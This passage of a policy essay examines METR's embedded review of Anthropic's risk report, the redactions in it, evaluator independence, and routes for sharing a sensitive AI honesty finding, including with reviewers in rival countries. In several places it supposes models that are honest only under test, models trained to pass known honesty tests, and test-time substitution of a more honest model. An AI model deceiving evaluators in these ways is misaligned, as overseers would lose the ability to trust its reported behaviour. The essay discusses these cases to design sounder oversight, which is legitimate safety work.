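The difference mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a risk needs more attention. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

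The private wording also seems to contain nothing a rival could use. Competitors already knew from the public report that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster. Learning that the company was unsure whether the speedup was just under or just over a factor of two would not help them train a better model. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but the private wording still became public, so by November the company presumably did not consider it dangerous. In August, Anthropic could have published the same sentence and kept the figures behind it private.

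The August figure and METR's headline estimate measure different things, so although both came out near two, one does not necessarily confirm the other. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared the recent improvement in Anthropic's models with their improvement in an earlier period, whatever the cause.

### Can readers trust METR's judgement?

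Before METR's November report appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any power METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people they audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

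The most convincing complaint is that the company has power over its evaluators. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors if it dislikes their report. Anthropic invited METR and could stop cooperating with it. Only a law, or a contract that is hard to end, would change that.

On the other hand, METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, that its August wording could have been more informative, and that its models might have crossed a warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have left out these awkward points. The headline result was a weaker test of METR's independence, because Anthropic broadly agreed with it and rapid acceleration supports Amodei's public argument that companies should slow down. A conclusion that Anthropic strongly disputes would be a better test.

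Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a different objection that would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could mark true or false. Cotra argues that under those conditions, researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Financial auditors can work in private because accountants have already agreed in public on accounting methods. METR had to invent much of its method for the November study, and outsiders cannot improve that method without seeing how METR dealt with the most difficult evidence.

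EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the October agreement that expertise and repeatable tests were important alongside access. A second team with the scores could repeat METR's calculations on the index, but it could not repeat a judgement based on evidence it had never seen.

Readers can still compare the conclusion with other sources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redactions but accepted the main result, which matched the visible pace of new models and what OpenAI and Anthropic were saying. This gives some support to the claim that progress has sped up, but much less to METR's guess that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, because nobody can see AI's share from outside.

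Members of the British parliament tried to see the missing evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's operations in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White described the information as highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers, but conceded the critics' main point, writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

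Anthropic's defence is that the realistic alternative would give the public less information. In its October announcement, Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It therefore let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. This defence has some force, because without METR the public would have had only the company's assurance that the factor was below two. It justifies showing the evidence to METR, but does not explain why METR should be the only outsider to see it.

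### Is the secret about safety or money?

In the two sabotage reports, Anthropic kept these reasons apart, citing misuse and commercial sensitivity separately in 2025 and labelling each passage by reason in March 2026. METR could check the labels because the two kinds of information were easy to tell apart. A detail that would help someone get around a company's security is dangerous in the hands of a criminal who will never train a model, whereas a note on how one model's training differed from the last is valuable mainly to a rival.

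The reason Anthropic gave in November covers both commercial and safety harms. Sharing information that could "accelerate other AI developers" would reduce the company's lead, which is a commercial harm. It would also help other companies build powerful models sooner, which is a safety harm if one believes, as Amodei does, that development is already moving too fast. Anthropic would want to delete the same paragraph for either reason, and even the people who decided may not know which one mattered more.

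Anthropic will give up some commercial secrecy when it sees enough benefit to safety. On the day White refused the committee's request, the company published its pretraining loss curve for the sake of safety, although rivals could learn from it. The two decisions may be consistent, since the evidence in METR's study could be far more useful to a rival than a loss curve. But it is fair to ask Anthropic to weigh the safety benefit of releasing that evidence against commercial secrecy too.

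Asking who could exploit the information is more practical than arguing about motives. If the only danger is that other developers would use it, Anthropic has a reason not to share it with them or make it public, since they would then read it. Anthropic has much less reason to keep it from a careful reader who does not build frontier models. This rules out tiered access that any qualified researcher can apply for, but it leaves several possible readers.

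Britain's AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate, since it already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. Once lawyers had checked the export rules, its staff could read the unredacted assessment on Anthropic's premises and tell Byrne's committee whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions. The MPs would not see any secrets, so they could not publish them by mistake. The institute depends on Anthropic's cooperation too, but it answers to a government and is less a part of METR's social circle.

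A second reader would be especially useful where the evidence has several interpretations. Anthropic could give the same files to two groups and ask each to write down its estimate before seeing the other's. If METR estimated 2 and the other group 1.9, readers would have better reason to trust both. If the other group estimated 1.2, readers would learn that the answer depends heavily on who reads the files. Anthropic could publish both numbers without releasing any redacted pages, so the need to protect the evidence from competitors would not be a reason to refuse.

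## One sensitive finding taken through each route

Suppose a US company changes how it trains its models and finds that they now report their own mistakes more honestly. It tested an old model and a new one on long tasks until each had made 400 mistakes. The old model reported 212 of its mistakes (53 per cent) and the new one reported 348 (87 per cent). The company then notices that the change also cuts the computing power needed for training by 15 per cent.

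Its file on the finding has four parts:

- a one-page claim
- the test statistics, with the tasks and scoring rules attached
- a nine-page training recipe
- a checkpoint, which is a copy of the new model's weights saved during training.

If the recipe didn't produce the saving, the company could publish it and hope every rival copied it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls side effects like this saving "capability externalities". The Council of Canadian Academies' *Identifying and Safeguarding Sensitive Research of Concern* advises researchers to consult outside specialists before sharing sensitive results widely.

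The saving also gives the company a financial reason to believe its own finding, so reviewers should know about the saving even if the public version leaves it out. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. That would matter here because a shareholder would profit if the company adopted the cheaper method.

### The six routes compared

| Route | Who decides | What the reviewer sees | Does nationality matter? | May the reviewer publish? | Can anyone appeal a refusal? |
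|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The company | All four parts | No | Yes | There is no refusal to appeal |
| Confidential review under export law | The company, and the Commerce Department if the law requires a licence | Whatever the company sends | Yes | Only what the contract allows | The company can appeal a denied licence within Commerce; a reviewer cannot appeal the company's refusal |
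| Government clearance | The agency | Officials see the whole draft; other scientists see what officials clear | Yes, agencies generally clear only citizens | Officials publish no review; the author may publish the cleared text | Yes, within the agency and then in court |
| Publication without methods | The company and the journal | The claim and the statistics | No | Yes | No |
| Tiered access | A non-profit's committee | The tasks and scoring rules as well, but probably not the recipe or checkpoint | Sometimes, because sending files abroad can be an export | Yes, within the non-disclosure terms | Applicants can reply to the committee that refused them |
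| Embedded evaluators | The company, by contract | Up to all four parts, on the premises | Yes, if an export order applies | Yes, after redactions | Only if the contract allows it |

Of the routes, government clearance gives the author the best way to appeal a decision. It also checks the finding least thoroughly, because the agency's reviewers look only for secrets. This route would apply to the company's file only in special cases, such as when one of the researchers has signed a secrecy agreement.

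If the company publishes the claim and the statistics without the methods, anyone can comment, but nobody can repeat the work. Officials in the H5N1 dispute never managed to supply the methods separately. Embedded evaluators can read the methods and question the people who wrote them, but the company may then delete the evaluators' best evidence, as Anthropic did with most of what METR found most informative in its November study.

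Confidential review can show an outsider as much as embedded evaluation, but the outsider may take a copy home. If the reviewer is foreign, the company would also have to check the export rules, because section 734.8 exempts only results that researchers are free to publish, and the company has decided to keep the recipe secret.

### What the contract changes

The row for embedded evaluators covers very different arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check. If the company in the example offered those terms, reviewers could read its account of the honesty test but not run the model.

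Apollo Research has negotiated more detailed terms with OpenAI, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

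One of Apollo's terms covers what evaluators hear from staff. Suppose a programmer tells an evaluator over lunch that the team tried three honesty tests and reported only the one that went well. Under a term like this, the evaluator could publish this only if the company formally confirmed it or the evaluator established it independently. If the company declined to confirm it, the evaluator could say so and explain how that limited the conclusions. Readers would then know that the company had declined to confirm something relevant, but they would not learn about the other two tests.

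The agreed scope of an evaluation can also exclude the recipe. METR's first assessment under its new agreement with OpenAI covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If the company in the example had made its change during pretraining, an evaluator with that scope might never examine it. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements but complained that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

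### Which mistakes each reviewer could find

The company's finding could be wrong in several ways, and some are much easier to discover than others.

| Possible mistake | What a reviewer needs | Routes that could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The improvement is too small to rule out chance | The statistics | All six |
| The scoring rules miss some kinds of mistake | The tasks and scoring rules | Open publication, confidential review, tiered access, embedded evaluators |
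| The model is honest only in this test | Use of the checkpoint | Open publication, confidential review, embedded evaluators |
| Something other than the training change made the model more honest | The recipe, and enough computing power to train models with and without the change | Open publication, confidential review, embedded evaluators |

A rise from 53 to 87 per cent across 400 mistakes is far too large to be chance, so anyone with the two counts can rule out the first possibility.

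The second is more worrying. The scoring program may recognise a mistake only when a task has one right answer. The model could then have learned to admit a wrong sum but not to mention that it had ignored half of a customer's instructions. A careful reader could notice this gap from the tasks and scoring rules alone, so tiered access would be enough to find it. A reviewer with the checkpoint could also give the model 100 tasks without a single right answer and count how often it admits a mistake.

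The last mistake in the table is the hardest to find. The company may have added better training data in the same month, and the data may have caused the whole improvement in honesty. If so, another developer that copied the training change without the data would get the saving but no improvement in honesty. A reviewer could test this by training two small models that differed only in the training change. Few outsiders could afford the experiment even if the company published everything, but an embedded evaluator might be able to use the company's computers.

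A company that can't decide how much to share could therefore start with the mistake it fears most. If it doubts the scoring, it can share the tasks this week while it continues to debate whether to share the recipe.

### Is the recipe worth withholding?

A simple calculation weighs the harm of helping rivals against the harm of missing a mistake:

- gain from withholding = harm avoided per month × months until others find the recipe
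- cost of withholding = chance of an undetected error × harm from that error

The chance in the second line should include only errors that publication would have exposed, because secrecy makes no difference to errors that nobody would have found anyway.

There seem to be no good measurements of how quickly rivals rediscover training recipes or how often outside reviewers find serious errors in alignment research, so the figures below are invented for illustration. Harm is measured in arbitrary points.

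| Estimate | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided per month | 5 points | 4 points |
| Months until others find the recipe | 12 | 10 |
| **Gain from withholding** | **60 points** | **40 points** |
| Chance of an undetected error | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Harm from that error | 1,000 points | 1,000 points |
| **Cost of withholding** | **20 points** | **100 points** |
| Better choice | Withhold | Publish |

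The chance of an undetected error determines whether the company should publish or withhold. If set A used set B's figure of 10 per cent, the expected loss from withholding would rise to 100 points and publication would become the better choice. If set A instead used both of set B's figures for the gain, the gain from withholding would fall only to 40 points, and the company should still withhold.

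The company only needs to know whether the chance is above or below a threshold. In set A, withholding is better if the chance is below 6 per cent, because 6 per cent of 1,000 points equals the gain of 60. In set B, the threshold is 4 per cent. The company is badly placed to judge which side of the threshold the chance is on, because it would have corrected any error it knew about. METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage reports revealed a mistaken answer in 2025 and problems with an experiment in 2026. Neither overturned the main conclusion, but both suggest that a company should hesitate before estimating the chance at 2 per cent.

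The time until others find the recipe could also change the answer. In set A, the gain falls below the loss if rivals need less than four months. They might be that quick, since Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that a lead of only months could still be important, especially if AI progress becomes much faster. Faster progress might shorten the wait but make each month of it more valuable, so the company should estimate the two figures together.

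The calculation leaves out the harm secrecy would do by letting other companies' models go on hiding mistakes that the recipe might have trained them to report. If that harm came to 2 points a month, the gain would fall from 60 to 36 in set A and from 40 to 20 in set B. Set A would still favour withholding.

It also treats publication and secrecy as the only choices. Suppose that in set B the company shows the recipe to embedded evaluators, who catch four-fifths of the errors that publication would have exposed. The chance of an undetected error falls from 10 to 2 per cent, and the expected loss from 100 points to 20. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the review immediately leaks the recipe, the expected gain from secrecy falls from 40 points to 36. The gain still exceeds the loss, so the company should keep the recipe from the public, whereas without the review it should have published.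 If the evaluators catch only half of the errors, the expected loss is 50 points and publication is better again.

### Could a reviewer in a rival country take part?

Chinese researchers could be unusually good critics of an American company's finding because they understand the subject and have little reason to protect the company's reputation. But they might also share the recipe with the developers the company most wants to keep it from.

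Bucknall and colleagues list four risks when rival countries cooperate on AI safety. The work may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to commit sabotage. The recipe in the example clearly poses the first two risks. But governments have shared parts of sensitive technologies with rivals before, and their experience suggests how a company might share some of the file.

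INTELSAT, an international consortium that the United States helped to found in 1964, built a satellite network for telephone calls and television. American and British engineers taught other countries in great detail how to run the ground stations. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were using INTELSAT stations. The United States was much more careful with launch sites because countries could adapt them for missiles. INTELSAT launched all its satellites from Florida until 1983.

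The company could try to divide its recipe in the same way. It could train small models with one element of the change at a time to see which element produced the honesty and which produced the saving. If they were different elements, it could share the first and keep the second. If one element did both, the company couldn't share how to produce the honesty without also revealing how to get the saving.

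In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were so simple that the economist Thomas Schelling thought a 12-year-old could understand them within minutes. Chinese scientists asked for help with older versions in the early 1990s but did not get it, apparently in part because American officials did not know how to discuss current locks without revealing too much about the weapons.

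RAND describes another objection to sharing launch controls. US policymakers feared that they would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness. A more honest model could similarly lead an army to rely on AI too soon, so the company might not want to send even a harmless version of its recipe to a military laboratory.

**Checking a claim independently.** In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* suggests that the Soviets had probably learned this from a spy, and that a Soviet satellite had photographed the site. The United States confirmed the report with its own surveillance before joining the effort to stop the test, so it did not have to trust the Soviets or know their source.

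A Chinese laboratory given the claim, the tasks and the scoring rules could run the test on its own models and report whether the scoring missed important mistakes. It could not confirm that the American model was honest, because a model on a private server is hard for outsiders to observe.

**An information barrier.** American and Russian weapons scientists worked on a closer equivalent during an exchange from 1994 to 2005. They wanted inspectors to be able to confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but the full measurements would also have revealed secrets about the material. Their solution was a shielded machine that took the measurements, compared them with an agreed threshold and showed only yes or no. It shut down if it detected tampering. The scientists demonstrated it at Los Alamos in 2000, but no arms agreement used it.

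The company could build a similar barrier around the checkpoint. A reviewer in Beijing would write 500 tasks, and a sealed computer would run the model on them and show only whether it had admitted at least 80 per cent of its mistakes. The reviewer would not receive the recipe, the weights or the model's answers. This fits what Bucknall and colleagues call verification, confirming a claim that somebody has already made. They consider verification more suitable for cooperation than evaluations of a model's full abilities, partly because the techniques for drawing out those abilities can also improve a rival's models.

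The comparison is limited because plutonium has a physical signature, whereas deciding whether a model has made a mistake often takes judgement. A yes-or-no display would also hide the odd answers that lead testers to concealed behaviour. The reviewer would have to trust that the computer was running the checkpoint in the file and not a more honest model prepared for the test. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a country could secretly build such a loophole into a verification system. They suggest developing the system in public and paying people to find its flaws.

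Cryptography has examples of both open cooperation and sabotage. In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to propose a new cipher and received 15 candidates from 12 countries. Public reviewers found successful attacks on five. The winner, by two Belgian cryptographers, became the Advanced Encryption Standard.

A few years later, the NSA persuaded American and international standards bodies to accept a random number generator with a secret weakness that let the agency predict its output. Some experts had objected, but the standards bodies deferred to the NSA's reputation. The scheme became public in 2013.

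American and Chinese researchers could jointly write an honesty test without either side sharing a recipe. Bucknall and colleagues consider it relatively safe to work together on agreed procedures. But a participant who knew which mistakes the test missed could train a dishonest model to pass it. The researchers should therefore let outsiders attack a draft, as NIST did, and write new tasks for the real test so that no model could be trained on them beforehand.

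### Would either government allow it?

Scientists from rival countries have worked together on subjects more sensitive than honesty tests. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, China's nuclear weapons establishment once welcomed US access to its most sensitive facilities. From 1994 to 1999, scientists from American and Chinese laboratories discussed how to guard nuclear material and built a demonstration facility in Beijing. Officials approved the topics in advance, checked the Chinese visitors' backgrounds and prepared the Americans for awkward questions.

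The Chinese side also declined a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests, because the data might have let the Americans work out the size of China's past explosions. An AI company could likewise reveal too much by sharing a harmless-looking figure that helps a rival interpret older figures.

The exchange ended because a congressional committee, chaired by Christopher Cox, accused it in 1999 of helping Chinese spies. Later assessments discredited many of the committee's claims, and there is no good public evidence that the exchange gave away important secrets. An AI company that invited a Chinese reviewer would face the same political risk even if its security were perfect.

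Experts disagree about how much cooperation to attempt now. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, called the near-term prospects for US nuclear cooperation with Russia or China "very dim", though not permanently. RAND thought it might be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where China already had experience. Bucknall and colleagues were more hopeful about some technical work, and found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers had written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other country. That is evidence that scientists can cooperate on work they intend to publish, but weak evidence of whether a company could share a secret.

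In the example, the company could sensibly start by sending a Chinese team the file's claim, statistics, tasks and scoring rules, once lawyers had checked the export rules. RAND warns that developers can use a test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better, but training a model on this test would at worst teach it to pass the test. The team could look for gaps in the scoring, and perhaps query the checkpoint through a barrier if both sides trusted one. The company should withhold the training recipe, so someone outside that team would have to check whether the training change caused the honesty.

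The company would also need to guard against a rival inventing a fault to make it abandon a useful method. It could require the Chinese team to name every task on which the team claims the model hid a mistake. An evaluator inside the company could then rerun those tasks and publish the result.
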